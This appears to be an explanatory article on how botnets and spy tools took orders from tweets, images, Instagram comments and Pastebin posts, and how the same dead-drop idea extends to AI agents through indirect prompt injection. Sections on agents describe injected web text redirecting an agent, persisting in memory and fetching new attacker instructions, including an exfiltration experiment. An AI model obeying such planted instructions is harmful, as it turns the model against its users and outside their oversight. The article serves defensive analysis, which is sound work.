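# Public posts, images and comments as control channels for AI agents

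## What a control channel is and why public content can serve as one

A control channel is a route by which an outsider can repeatedly give a system new orders, as opposed to misleading it once. People who break into computers need such channels to control the machines afterwards. Since at least 2009, when a botnet took its orders from a Twitter account, some of them have left those orders in posts, images and comments on ordinary public websites. The same practice can also target AI agents, which are language models that read material and act through tools, for example by browsing, running code or sending messages. Many agents read public pages as part of their work, and text a stranger leaves there can change what they do next.

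### Botnets and their control servers

A botnet is a group of compromised machines that take orders from one operator. The word combines "robot" and "network", according to the *Botnet* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency. The owners typically notice nothing. Their routers, cameras and PCs keep working while the operator uses them to flood websites with traffic, steals from them or sells access to other criminals.

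The operator has to send each machine its current orders, and often wants a reply. The means of sending those orders and receiving the replies is called command and control, or C2. MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, notes that attackers commonly make this traffic look like the normal traffic of the network they are in.

The simplest control channel is a server at a fixed address. The operator writes the address into the malware, and every infected machine contacts it at intervals. One server is cheap to run, but the whole botnet depends on its address. An analyst who captures a copy of the malware can often extract the address. Companies can then block the address on their own networks, and police with a warrant can seize the server or the domain name.

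In March 2026 American investigators targeted the control infrastructure of four botnets at once: Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* reports more than three million infected devices, and more than 200,000 attack commands from Aisuru alone. Nobody could have cleaned that many devices in a day, so investigators used warrants to seize domains, virtual servers and other infrastructure, aiming to cut the devices off from the people giving the orders.

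Operators have tried several ways round this weakness. Some malware carries a fallback address, and some computes new domain names on a schedule, so that defenders face thousands of possible addresses. The U.S. Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* explains that machines infected by Sality, a botnet active since 2003, passed commands directly to one another rather than through a central server. An international operation disrupted Sality only at the end of August 2026, and Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, credits the peer-to-peer design for its long life. But building a peer-to-peer network requires skill that posting a comment does not.

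### Dead drops on popular sites

In espionage, a dead drop is a place where one spy leaves a message for another to collect later, so the two never meet. The online equivalent is content, posted on an ordinary public site, that contains orders or the address of the server that gives them. The site, such as GitHub, X or a wiki, is called the host platform, and its staff usually don't know what the content is for.

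Malware that reads a dead drop to find its control server is called a dead drop resolver, though MITRE's ATT&CK entry *Web Service* (2020) applies the term to the posted content itself. The entry, last revised in September 2026, lists 28 malware families, groups and campaigns. The host platforms listed include GitHub, YouTube, Google Docs, Steam and technical forums.

The first of three advantages a popular site gives an attacker is traffic that looks normal. Machines in an office probably visit Google or a social network all day, so one more visit doesn't stand out. These sites also encrypt their connections, so someone watching the network can see which site a machine contacted but little of what it fetched.

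The second advantage for an attacker is that few organisations are willing to block the domain. A company can block an unknown server without disrupting its work, but blocking GitHub stops its programmers from working. MITRE recommends web proxies that refuse connections to unauthorised services, which is sound advice, but it helps only with services the organisation can do without.

Third, the platform hosts the page for free, and its engineers keep it online. The attacker doesn't rent a server, so there is no payment record with a hosting company.

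A post that holds only a server's address also helps the operator hide and replace that server. An analyst who takes the malware apart finds a link to a public page, not the server's address. If defenders seize the server, the operator edits the post and the infected machines find the replacement. The espionage and crime group APT41 did this in a campaign against US state governments, keeping pointers on two technical forums and updating them frequently. However, the operator now depends on the host platform, which can delete the post or the account. Attackers can reduce this dependence by using the platform as a backup. Some components of the spy program MiniDuke, for example, turned to Twitter only when no built-in server answered.

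MITRE distinguishes this pointer arrangement from two others, in which the public site carries the orders themselves. In one-way communication, the infected machine reads orders from a post and returns any results by another route or not at all. In two-way communication, it also replies through the site, for instance by commenting on a forum or updating a shared document.

### How an AI agent reads a web page

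*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system that perceives its environment, keeps track of its state over several turns, carries out plans towards a goal, and changes its surroundings through tools or messages to other agents. Reading the web is one step in this process. Suppose a user asks an agent to compare three suppliers. The model produces a request to open a page. Ordinary software called a fetcher downloads the page, converts it to text and adds the text to the model's input, which already contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and the results of earlier steps. The model uses all of this to produce its next step, which may be to open another page, send an email or run a command on the user's computer.

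The text that reaches the model differs slightly from the page a person would see. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, measured this in the autumn of 2026 by putting unguessable codes on harmless test pages, asking commercial AI search services about them and logging every request. The fetchers of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI showed no sign of running the scripts that fill in much of a modern page, and xAI's read only the first half megabyte of a long page. All three companies' services also kept copies of pages and used a page fetched for one customer to answer another's question. After a page changed, answers could reflect the old version for about half an hour to more than a day. Some models would therefore presumably still read a malicious comment for a while after a site removed it, though the study did not test malicious content.

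The step that matters most for control channels comes after the fetch, when the software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's page into a single sequence of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. These sources carry very different authority, but the same network handles them all. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) states that the model has no hard architectural boundary between instructions and data. Developers mark where each part begins and ends, and they train models to rank the user above a web page. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels and warnings as useful engineering practice, but not a security boundary.

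In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of four open models. They used identical passages under different role labels, so that the classifiers could learn only what a label does to the model. They then labelled messages written by real users as tool output, the category for web pages. The models' internal activity still registered the messages mostly as the user speaking, with average scores of 76 to 88 per cent depending on the model, because the models were going by how the text sounded.

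The same confusion predicted whether attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send away a private file, with the injected command held constant, the attack worked 2 per cent of the time where the command registered least as user text and 70 per cent where it registered most. Ye and colleagues argue that a model may resist an injection because it recognises where the text came from or because it has seen that kind of attack in training, and that only the first kind of resistance carries over to new attacks. Their evidence suggests the second explanation, but it comes from models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and they leave larger ones to future work. In a separate test, most of the models they tried ignored plainly worded injections almost every time.

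The problem has lasted because language models, unlike databases, do not separate commands from data. In SQL injection, an old attack on websites, someone types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the data separately. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that defences for language models try to impose that separation on a technology that lacks it. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the guidance's author, who thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully close the gap.

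### The first systematic account, from 2023

Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in material that an AI system reads while doing a task its user gave it. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the concept and gave the first systematic account of it in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), when companies had just begun to connect chatbots to search engines. Most earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that the attacker could instead leave text where the model was likely to retrieve it, such as on a website or in a social media post.

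They tried some of their attacks on Bing Chat and GitHub Copilot, but showed remote control only on a chat application they had built on GPT-4. In the first demonstration, an earlier injection had already compromised the model. Before answering each user request, the model fetched whatever instructions were on a mock attacker's server, then carried on with the conversation. In the test, the new instructions made it talk like a pirate. In a second demonstration, the application had a simple memory, and the injected text led the model to save part of the attack as a note. After a reset, the model behaved normally until the user asked it to look up the previous conversation, when the note compromised it again.

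The tools in the test application returned prepared content and could not reach any real system, and the models are long out of date, so the results don't show how often such an attack would work today. The tests did establish, before agents were in wide use, that text alone could reproduce two things malware does, contacting its operator and surviving a restart.

### Installed malware and steered agents

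Malware that reads a dead drop is already on the machine, and its author programmed it to visit a certain page, find the orders and carry them out. The same page doesn't harm a person who reads it or a clean computer that loads it.

An agent needs no such preparation. It may be working properly on a legitimate task for its owner when it reads text that redirects it to serve someone else. The NCSC describes this as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". A deputy holds powers on another's behalf, and an attacker who lacks those powers persuades the deputy to use them. The damage depends on what the owner has allowed the agent to do. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) adds that one poisoned page can affect every user whose application retrieves it, with no extra effort by the attacker.

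Controlling an agent through public content is less reliable than controlling malware. Malware responds to the same command the same way every time, while a model may ignore an injected instruction, follow half of it or mention it to the user. The attacker also cannot be sure that any agent will read the page. But one of the better clues to a dead drop is weaker when an agent fetches the content. MITRE advises defenders to look for programs that fetch content containing a disguised server address from common web services, and agents fetch all sorts of content from these services as part of their normal work.

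### When an injection becomes a control channel

In most injections, an agent reads a page and does something its user did not ask for, and the effect ends with the session. An injected instruction may also have no effect at all, because no model obeys it. An injection becomes a control channel only when the agent returns for new instructions or keeps the old ones after the session ends.

Returning for new instructions is the stronger form, because the attacker can change them at will. An agent that only keeps old instructions in its memory or settings gives the attacker persistence, meaning that the instructions outlast the session that introduced them. Persistence falls under the same test because the stored text keeps steering later sessions without a second injection, and because it can include an instruction to go back for new ones.

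Brodt and colleagues set a stricter standard. They use the word promptware for prompt injections that behave like malware and pass through several stages, and they recognise a command-and-control stage only if the attack persists and fetches new instructions from the internet. Of the 36 incidents and studies they analysed, from February 2023 to January 2026, two meet this standard. They consider the first to be a demonstration against ChatGPT in October 2024, and the other is an attack on Microsoft Copilot reported in January 2026. They do not count cases in which an injected agent installed ordinary malware that then called its own server. That seems right, because the agent is only the way in, and the result is an ordinary infected machine.

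The two standards differ mainly on stored instructions that never change, which meet only the looser one. Most published evidence about injections concerns something short of control by either standard. Chu reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark that measures attacks lasting from one session to the next. A low success rate on a common benchmark is therefore little evidence of whether a successful attack would keep steering the agent in later sessions.

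Such channels can be covert in two ways. Some content is hidden from human readers, such as text in a page's source that the browser does not display, or an image carrying a message that viewers do not notice. Other content is visible but unremarkable, such as a comment under a celebrity's photograph, one bug report among thousands, or a post of meaningless characters that looks like spam. A moderator who searches only for hidden text will miss this second kind.

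## Malware that took orders from tweets, images and comments, 2009 to 2018

### The Twitter account upd4t3

In August 2009 a Twitter account named upd4t3 was posting single lines of seemingly random letters and numbers, each of which was an encoded web link. Infected PCs fetched the posts, decoded the links and downloaded malware from them. Alia (2009), writing for the security company F-Secure in *Twitter Turned Botherder*, said this appeared to be the first time a botnet's command structure had included Twitter.

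Jose Nazario, who managed security research at the network security company Arbor Networks, found the account on 13 August while looking for evidence about who had been flooding Twitter with traffic, at times knocking it offline. Arbor kept a database of connections made by malware and in attacks, so he searched it for connections to Twitter. A handful looked suspicious, and one turned out to be a bot, he told Peters (2009) in *Who Are These Followers And Followees of the Twitter Botnet?*

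The infected PCs read the account's RSS feed, a plain file that lists an account's latest posts and that anyone could fetch without a Twitter account. The public profile didn't show who read the feed, so nobody could have used it to work out which machines were taking orders or how many there were. The profile showed seven followers and 20 followed accounts, including LIFE magazine and the comedian Eddie Izzard. Peters guessed that most of these were for show, because an account that posts regularly to nobody might raise suspicion.

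The operator wanted passwords for Brazilian banks. Symantec's *Twittering Botnets* (2009) identified the downloaded program as one that had been around since 2003 and imitated the screens of certain Brazilian banks. Antivirus companies had had six years to learn to recognise it, which helps explain why the operator needed a way to keep sending replacements. In SC Media's *Twitter used as botnet command-and-control hub*, Nazario described new versions going out every few hours to avoid detection. This seems to have worked fairly well, as The Register's *Twitter transformed into botnet command channel* reported that 46 per cent of the major antivirus tools recognised the original bot but only 22 per cent recognised the updates.

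The Christian Science Monitor's *Hacker used Twitter to control infected PCs* put the botnet at a couple of hundred machines, mostly in Brazil, when some botnets had hundreds of thousands. Nazario said the method was not sophisticated but was effective.

It is less clear how much control the account gave the operator. Symantec's analysts, who were still studying the malware, had so far seen it read the feed only once, much as a program reads a settings file. That seems to conflict with Nazario's description of infected PCs listening for updates. If Symantec was right, each machine took a single order, and the operator could change only what later victims downloaded. The account would then have been more like a distribution point than a channel for repeated commands.

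Twitter suspended upd4t3 as soon as Nazario reported it. Google also closed an account with the same user name on Jaiku, a similar service it owned. Peters reported that the user had already abandoned a third account, on Tumblr, but SonicWall's *New Botnet controlled via Twitter* (2009) listed Tumblr among the sites that had suspended the account. Nazario suspected that at least two more Twitter accounts served the same purpose and thought the operator was probably using others.

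### Two detectors from 2010

Researchers had discussed botnets run through social networks since 2007, and upd4t3 was a real example of what they had expected. In *Social Network-Based Botnet Command-and-Control* (2010), Kartaltepe, Morales and colleagues at the University of Texas at San Antonio analyzed it and proposed two ways to detect its successors. They presented the paper at ACNS, a conference on applied cryptography and network security.

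Twitter had already closed the account, so Kartaltepe and colleagues obtained a copy of the malware and redirected it to their own server. They wrote the posts themselves and supplied the original password-stealing program, which tried to contact a bank in Brazil. When they made the connection fail, the malware tried the Jaiku account, which was also gone, then looked up one last domain name, which was no longer registered, and stopped producing network traffic. Their conference slides listed the reliance on one account name at two sites as a weakness that made the botnet easy to dismantle once discovered. Discovering it was harder, and they pointed out that Nazario had found the account by "digging around" and that defenders needed a more systematic method.

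The platform would run their first detector. A classifier would use the shape of each new post's text, such as the length of its words, to judge whether it was natural language or an encoded string. The system would also follow plain links to see whether they led to programs or compressed files. Once an account had enough suspicious posts, visitors would see a warning in place of its messages. The classifier didn't require the account's history or the language of the post, provided the language used the Roman alphabet.

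To test the classifier, Kartaltepe and colleagues collected 4,000 ordinary messages from 200 Twitter accounts and generated 400 encoded commands. They trained it on 70 per cent of each set and tested it on the rest. It made no mistakes on two standard encodings. On two altered versions of these, it missed 1.25 per cent of commands in the first and 12.5 per cent in the second. It also wrongly flagged 3.25 per cent of ordinary messages in the second. These figures come from the paper's text, and its table swaps the misses and the false alarms. Accuracy fell sharply when ordinary words surrounded the altered commands.

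Despite the perfect score, the system could still raise many false alarms on a real platform. One message in eleven in the data was a command, whereas almost none on Twitter would be. The test portion contained only about 1,200 ordinary messages, so even with no false alarms in the test, the actual rate could be as high as roughly one in 400. Kartaltepe and colleagues calculated that their system could serve Twitter's 15 million users by checking about 15 million messages a day. At a rate of one in 400, it would flag more than 37,000 harmless messages a day.

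The second detector would run on the PC and watch what programs did. It flagged a program only if its network traffic was dubious and it also either concealed itself or had an unreliable origin. Kartaltepe and colleagues defined each condition by behaviour that software could record:

- Dubious traffic meant requests to social networks, together with the processing of encoded text or the download of suspicious files.
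- A program concealed itself if it showed no window and took no input from the user.
- Its origin was unreliable if it copied itself or inserted code into other programs, and also lacked a verified digital signature.

The researchers ran 24 programs for four hours each. Eighteen were browsers, feed readers and Twitter clients, and four were older bots that didn't use social networks. The other two were the upd4t3 malware and a more advanced successor that the researchers had written themselves. The detector flagged exactly those two. This is encouraging, but only one was real malware, because the researchers had no other examples to test, and they analysed recordings afterwards rather than detecting malware live. Monitoring one to five programs also added between 13 and 29 per cent to the load on the processor.

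The rule also reflects how people used computers in 2010, when it was unusual for a program to connect to social networks without showing a window. An AI agent working in the background today could match much of the rule's description while doing what its owner asked.

Kartaltepe and colleagues acknowledged that the main gap in their defence was orders disguised as normal text, which would get past the platform's classifier and probably a human reader too. The detector on the PC might still catch the malware by its behaviour, unless the malware also passed for an ordinary program. The researchers hoped that monitoring deeper in the operating system and across whole networks would help with such cases.

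### HAMMERTOSS and its daily Twitter accounts

The tactic was still quite rare in July 2010, according to *How Attackers Use Social Networks for Command and Control Operations* (Prince, 2010). Five years later, the security company FireEye described a spying tool that used it far more carefully. FireEye's *HAMMERTOSS* (2015) attributes the tool to APT29, a group it suspects the Russian government sponsors. MITRE ATT&CK's *APT29* records a later attribution of the group to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. APT29 was also behind MiniDuke, the spy program that used Twitter as a backup.

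HAMMERTOSS came in two versions. The simpler one contacted a fixed server. The other checked Twitter first, using a rule that generated a different account name each day, so there was no single account for defenders to find and close. The operators knew the rule too, and when they had orders to give, they registered that day's name in advance and posted a tweet. Otherwise they left the name unregistered, and the malware tried a new one the next day.

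The tweet contained a link and a hashtag. The link led to a page, either on GitHub or on a website the group had broken into, that displayed a normal-looking picture. The group had hidden encrypted data in the picture file, a technique called steganography. To decrypt the data, the malware combined its own key with a few characters from the hashtag.

In FireEye's worked example, the hidden order made the malware list the programs running on the victim's machine and upload the list to a cloud storage account, where the operators could collect it at any time. Both the orders and the stolen data travelled through services that many companies use every day. The operators typically restricted when the malware made contact. The sample in this example made no contact until after 3 April 2015, and then checked Twitter only on weekdays, when traffic from an office would attract less attention.

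The steganography was basic, and FireEye thought that anyone who checked the picture would readily notice the extra data. But an investigator could not decrypt the data without also having the tweet and a copy of the malware. Only someone who had taken the malware apart could work out which account names it would try. Each copy could generate hundreds of names a year, and the operators might register very few of them.

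FireEye's analysts found the malware on a client's network in early 2015, as Computerworld's *Russian hackers use Twitter to mask sneaky data theft* (2015) reports. They were investigating a wider intrusion at the time, according to Threatpost's *New Hammertoss Espionage Tool Tied to MiniDuke Gang*, and by July they had found it at only one organisation. When FireEye published its report, only five of 56 antivirus tools flagged a publicly available sample, and that sample's Twitter account was still active.

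FireEye's report says that some of the tweeted links led to compromised websites, and the simpler version of the malware depended on a fixed server, which defenders could block once they knew its address. One of the analysts, Jen Weedon, therefore slightly overstated the problem when she told Threatpost that "there's no compromised infrastructure to look for and block". She was right about the Twitter and GitHub stages, where a defender would see only visits to well-known sites.

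FireEye describes no takedown. It expected the group to put its pictures elsewhere if GitHub was blocked, and to switch to the version of HAMMERTOSS that didn't use Twitter if Twitter was monitored. The operators could also delete old accounts and pictures if someone began to research them. Closing the channel might not have removed the group from the network, because FireEye believed that HAMMERTOSS was probably a backup for two main tools. In SC Media's *HAMMERTOSS malware represents culmination of 'best practices' for cyber attackers*, Weedon therefore advised companies to keep monitoring inside their networks as well as trying to keep intruders out.

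### Turla's comment on a Britney Spears photo

HAMMERTOSS needed accounts that its operators had registered. In 2017 Turla, a group that had spied on governments and diplomats for years, instead used a comment under someone else's picture. WeLiveSecurity (2017), the research blog of the security company ESET, describes the case.

While following Turla's attacks on websites that its targets were likely to visit, many of them embassy sites, ESET's researchers found a malicious Firefox extension. It was probably an update of one that the security company Bitdefender had already described. WeLiveSecurity first published a wrong account of how the extension reached victims and corrected it two weeks later. According to the correction, the extension could have spread through a forged copy of a Swiss security company's website, which asked visitors to install it.

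Once installed, the extension could run files, send them to its operators, download new ones and list the contents of folders. Its code did not contain the address of the control server that issued these commands, so the extension got the address from the comments on a photo on Britney Spears's official Instagram account. It performed a calculation on each comment, and only one gave the required result. The extension extracted the last part of a shortened web link from that comment, and the link led to a server that Turla had used before.

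The photo dated from early January 2017, and someone posted the comment on 6 February. It read like a clumsy message from a fan. Spears's staff and Instagram's moderators could presumably have deleted it, but they had no particular reason to, because it contained no visible link or threat and they could not have known from reading it that malware was searching for it.

The link-shortening service's public statistics showed 17 visits in February, around the time of the comment. WeLiveSecurity considered this quite low and thought it might indicate a test run. The number is consistent with a test but doesn't prove one, since a group that spies on a few diplomats may not need many more victims. One machine can account for several visits, so 17 is a useful upper limit on this channel's reach that month. Researchers rarely get such a limit, because platforms don't normally publish who has read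 a comment.

WeLiveSecurity doesn't report that Instagram removed the comment. The researchers expected the extension to stop working in its existing form because it relied on browser functions that Mozilla was about to withdraw. Firefox would no longer load add-ons of that type from version 57 onwards, so any successor would have to be very different.

### The Twitter memes of 2018

The tweets in the HAMMERTOSS case gave the location of a picture containing commands, but in 2018 someone posted such pictures on Twitter itself. Trend Micro's *Malicious Memes that Communicate with Malware* (2018) describes two memes with commands hidden in the image files, posted on 25 and 26 October by an account created in 2017. Malware on an infected PC searched the account for images, downloaded them and extracted the command to take a screenshot.

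The malware accepted four other commands, which listed the running programs, copied the clipboard's contents, reported the user's name and listed the files in certain folders. All five commands gathered information, and none damaged the machine. The malware got the address of the server for its results from a page on Pastebin, a site where anyone can post text. It therefore depended on that public page as well as the one that carried its orders.

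The Pastebin page gave a private address, which works only inside a local network. Trend Micro thought it might be a placeholder. If so, the malware was not sending its screenshots anywhere useful, and the operation was either unfinished or a trial. Trend Micro did not observe how the malware reached computers and reported no number of victims. It said the malware did not come from Twitter, so just seeing the memes there was harmless.

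Trend Micro stressed that the only way to take down this channel was to disable the account. Twitter had disabled it by 13 December, seven weeks after the first meme.

### How defenders found the channels

In at least three of these cases, malware or its traffic led researchers to the posts. Nazario searched records of malicious connections, FireEye's analysts were investigating a break-in, and ESET's researchers obtained the Firefox extension before they knew that any Instagram comment was involved. Trend Micro doesn't explain how it first came across the memes, but its account is also based on analysis of the malware. None of the published reports credits a moderator or an ordinary user with noticing a strange post.

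The malware had to contain some rule for finding the right account or comment, so an analyst who took it apart could follow the rule to the post. Starting from the post was much harder. A moderator looking at the comments under the Spears photo could not tell which one the malware was looking for, or tell from a picture with extra data in it who was meant to read that data. The posts by upd4t3 were the exception because they used a standard encoding that a platform could have searched for, as Kartaltepe and colleagues showed soon afterwards.

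This record is somewhat biased. Security companies, whose business is analysing malware, published the reports on the last three cases. If a platform noticed such an account and quietly closed it, there would probably be no report. The four cases are therefore good evidence that malware analysis can uncover these channels, but weak evidence about how often platforms find them unaided.

Investigators lose much of this advantage with AI agents, because there may be no malware to take apart and no fixed rule to follow. They would have to start from a record of what the agent read and did, if its owner kept one.

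Investigators also have limited time. FireEye and WeLiveSecurity both warned that an operator can edit or delete a post at any time. An analyst who obtains the malware late may find the post gone and never learn what the orders were. But operators don't always delete their posts, and they don't control every copy. ESET's researchers could still read Turla's comment when they examined the extension, and a copy of upd4t3's page remained in Google's cache after Twitter had suspended the account.

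Removing the content stops new orders from that source but leaves the malware on the machine. In the San Antonio experiment, the upd4t3 malware became inactive when its sources failed. HAMMERTOSS treated a missing account as a day without orders, so if Twitter had suspended one, the malware would have looked for the next account name the following day.

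## How widespread dead drops became and how well removal worked

The cases from upd4t3 to the Twitter memes were discovered one at a time and give little idea of how common the practice was. Two later studies led by Georgia Tech, with researchers from the US Military Academy and help from the cloud security company Netskope, tried to measure it. In both, the researchers also reported what they found to the host platforms and recorded how much of it disappeared.

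### Ten thousand samples and 29 services

*Hiding in Plain Sight*, presented by Yao, Fuller and colleagues at USENIX Security in 2023, reported on 10,000 malware samples. They counted any malware that used a web service in place of the attacker's own server, whether to fetch orders, find a control server, download a program or deliver stolen files, so their count covers more than dead drops.

Malware may stop running if its content has been removed, so the researchers built a tool, Marsea, that responds to the malware's network requests with invented data. It explores how the program would behave with different responses and tracks where the data goes. If the data ends up in a file, a command or a new connection, the malware is misusing the service. If the data isn't used, the malware was probably only checking that the computer was online, which many programs do by contacting a popular site.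 The researchers tested Marsea on 20 samples that they had also analyzed by hand. It found 40 of the 43 misuses, while just running the samples revealed five.

For the collection, the researchers drew 3,000 Windows programs at random from VirusTotal, a service that checks submitted files with many antivirus tools, taking 1,000 from each year from 2020 to 2022. Netskope supplied the other 7,000 samples, which it suspected of misusing web services. Marsea found 893 samples in the whole collection that misused web services. They came from 97 malware families and used 29 services.

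The random samples are the better guide to how common the practice was. Of the 1,000 samples from 2020, 53 relied entirely on web services. The number rose to 141 for 2021 and 173 for 2022, an increase of 226 per cent. Most samples still used only the attackers' own servers, but their number fell from 942 to 813.

Among the samples that relied on web services, the number that used one to look up another server's address rose from 4 to 19 to 33. This category is the closest match to dead drop resolvers, though it is somewhat broader. In the full collection, 118 samples got their next address from dynamic DNS services, which let a customer keep changing the address behind a domain name and have no posts for moderators to review.

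The total of 893 in 10,000 is not a good estimate of how common the practice is in malware generally. It includes 402 of the random files (13 per cent), counting those that used both web services and attackers' servers, but only 491 of Netskope's 7,000 (7 per cent). One would expect the higher rate in Netskope's files, since someone had picked them out as suspicious. Yao and colleagues explain the difference by noting that 32 per cent of Netskope's files used web services only to check the connection, but that leaves about 60 per cent of them unaccounted for.

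### Two delays, and the Zusy example

Yao and colleagues defined two periods in the life of malicious content. The response delay runs from the day the attacker creates the content to the day VirusTotal first receives the malware that uses it. The post-detection window runs from that submission until the host platform removes the content. Defenders probably don't know about the malware during the response delay, but after that they have a copy and could act on it.

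The researchers illustrated both with Zusy, malware that mined cryptocurrency on its victims' computers. Its operator put the mining program's settings in a Pastebin post in December 2021 and used no control server. Someone submitted the malware to VirusTotal 21 days after the post went up, and the post-detection window was 108 days. The post was therefore available for more than four months, and for most of that time antivirus companies could have examined the malware. Pastebin removed the post when the researchers reported it.

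The post had 796 views, which Yao and colleagues read as up to 796 victims. Like the 17 visits to Turla's shortened link, this is an upper limit, because one machine that checked the post every hour for a month would add about 720 views.

Yao and colleagues estimated that malware using 33 pieces of content could have infected up to 909,788 victims, but the estimate is rather weak. A single Pastebin post with 793,381 views accounted for 87 per cent of it, and the researchers acknowledge that repeated visits and automated crawlers probably inflated the figure. The estimate also omits any victims on several services that don't publish view counts.

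The average response delay was 253 days, which the researchers calculated from 129 pieces of content that were still online on 15 services. Delays varied widely by service, averaging 59 days for files on Google Drive, 583 for content on GitHub and 813 for files on Dropbox. GitHub and Dropbox held only 37 of the 129 items, but without them the average would be about 95 days.

The 253-day figure probably overstates the usual delay, for two reasons. The calculation excluded content that a platform had already removed or that its operator had deleted, so long-lived content was more likely to be counted. On GitHub, the study measured whole repositories, the folders that hold a project's files, so the delay may include time before an attacker added anything malicious. In the paper's results, 253 days is the time before detection, although the conclusion describes it as the time the content remained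 available, which was usually longer.

Yao and colleagues don't give a usable average for the post-detection window. They ended the window at the operator's last edit rather than at removal, which produced an average of minus 49 days because many operators had last edited their content before anyone submitted the malware. But operators last edited GitHub content an average of 173 days after detection, so some were still maintaining their pages months after defenders could have found them. Other pages needed no maintenance. A WordPress page that the Symmi malware used to find its next server went up in 2011 and was still there in 2022.

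### Half removed, but not evenly

Yao and colleagues reported all 129 items to the companies hosting them, with evidence of the malware that used each. The companies had removed 65 of them (50 per cent) by the time the paper was published. Google and GitHub removed 12 of the 69 items reported to them (17 per cent), and took an average of 138 and 103 days respectively to respond. The other companies removed 53 of 60 (88 per cent) within two weeks.

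The researchers recommended that companies cooperate more closely with people who file reports by replying and keeping them informed. Some companies offered only a form or a button, and Google's gave no way to attach evidence. The complaint seems reasonable, but the study's results don't show that replying leads to removal. GitHub corresponded with the researchers but removed only one of 27 items. Pastebin offered only one-way reporting and removed all 13 of its items, in an average of one day.

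A single report could also lead to many more removals. The researchers started with a Pastebin post that the Ursu malware used, looked through its author's other posts and found one that pointed to a second account. Pastebin eventually removed 76 further posts. In four other cases, operators had moved their content to a different account or service, changing the account name each time. The researchers recognised the content because it kept the same text or format.

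### Searching with the malware's own decoder

The second study, *Enhanced Web Application Security Through Proactive Dead Drop Resolver Remediation*, was narrower and considered only malware that reads public content to find its control server. Fuller, Yao and colleagues presented it at ACM CCS, another security conference, in October 2025.

If an operator disguises a server's address in a post, each copy of the malware has to contain the method for decoding it. Someone who extracts that method can try it on other content, which can reveal posts that use the same disguise, even if they hide a different address. A search for text identical to a known dead drop would miss posts with a different address.

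The researchers' tool, VADER, does the extraction in three stages. First it runs the malware on invented data, much as Marsea does, and checks whether the malware then connects to an address derived from the content it fetched. If so, the sample is a dead drop resolver. VADER then isolates the part of the calculation that turned the content into an address. Finally, it compares that part with reference versions of common decoding methods and produces an ordered list of steps, which the researchers call a recipe.

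A platform's staff could run the decoding steps on the posts it hosts and pick out any results that look like internet addresses. They would then check these against lists of known malicious servers, because people also post encoded addresses for harmless reasons.

In one demonstration, the researchers took a sample of the Mudrop malware, which read a WordPress page, and used its recipe to find three more WordPress pages, each hiding a different address. In another, they applied a recipe from the Banload malware to randomly selected Pastebin posts and found 13 unreported dead drops, seven of which led to the same server as the original. Pastebin's own staff could search far more of the site than the researchers, who had only an outsider's access.

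VADER recognised 23 of 25 known dead drop resolvers in a preliminary test. Fuller and colleagues then ran it on 100,000 Windows samples submitted to VirusTotal between 2012 and 2022. It identified 8,906 dead drop resolvers from 110 malware families, which read 273 dead drops on seven services. The paper's breakdown by service totals only 200 drops, and the published text doesn't explain the difference. Pastebin accounted for 68 per cent of the resolver samples, with nearly 5,000 of them from 2021 and 2022.

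Seven decoding recipes covered all 8,906 samples. This is the most encouraging result for defenders, because a platform could search for a handful of patterns instead of analysing every new piece of malware. This may be harder with newer malware. The collection contained no decoding methods invented from scratch and none of the advanced protection that some malware authors use to obstruct analysis, which Fuller and colleagues say would require more human effort. It is also unclear whether the approach would work for AI agents, which need no built-in decoder.

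### What the two collections can and cannot measure

VADER identified 8.9 per cent of its samples as using a web service to look up a server. Marsea's figure of 893 in 10,000 is almost identical, but only by coincidence, because it covers many kinds of misuse. Fewer than 2 per cent of Marsea's random samples used a web service to look up a server. VADER's share was more than four times higher, partly, it seems, because Fuller and colleagues selected malware that contacted at least one popular web service. Neither percentage is a reliable estimate of the share of all malware that uses dead drops.

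Counting samples also exaggerates the number of operations. Criminals often produce many slightly different copies of a program to avoid antivirus tools, and each copy counts as a sample. VADER's collection had about 33 samples for every dead drop, so the spike in Pastebin samples in 2021 and 2022 could reflect a few busy operators.

Both studies undercount rare, careful malware. VirusTotal can only supply files that someone has found and submitted, and both studies required more than one antivirus tool to flag each file. A spying tool like HAMMERTOSS would probably be missing from such a collection or be one sample among thousands.

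Both collections also end in 2022 and cover only Windows programs. *The Invisible Ink of the Android Malware World* (2026) examines the use of covert channels on phones over time.

### The 72 new dead drops and the 94.4 per cent

Fuller and colleagues also tested their recipes on recorded network traffic that the company Netresec makes available to researchers. They found 72 more dead drops on 11 services. These dead drops hid 67 control server addresses, 43 of which were still active.

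The service providers removed 68 of the 72 newly found drops, or 94.4 per cent, although the paper's introduction could give the impression that this percentage covers all the drops in the study. The paper also reports a 57.1 per cent increase in the number of services, from seven to eleven, but the abstract presents this as an increase in dead drops.

The removal rate rose from 50 per cent in the first study to 94.4 per cent in the later one, but most of the difference probably comes from where the content was hosted. More than half of the 129 items in the first study were on Google's services or GitHub, which removed few of them. Only two of the 72 new drops were on GitHub, and none were on Google's services. Excluding Google and GitHub, the first study's removal rate was 88 per cent.

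The 72 drops also lack an independent check. Many services don't reveal enough about an account to show what its owner intended, so Fuller and colleagues relied on the provider's decision. They counted a drop as genuine if the provider removed it and as a false positive if it stayed up. They found four false positives and treated that number as an upper limit, because a provider might ignore a genuine drop. But a provider might also delete a harmless post because a university research team had complained about it, and they would then have counted that post as a genuine drop.

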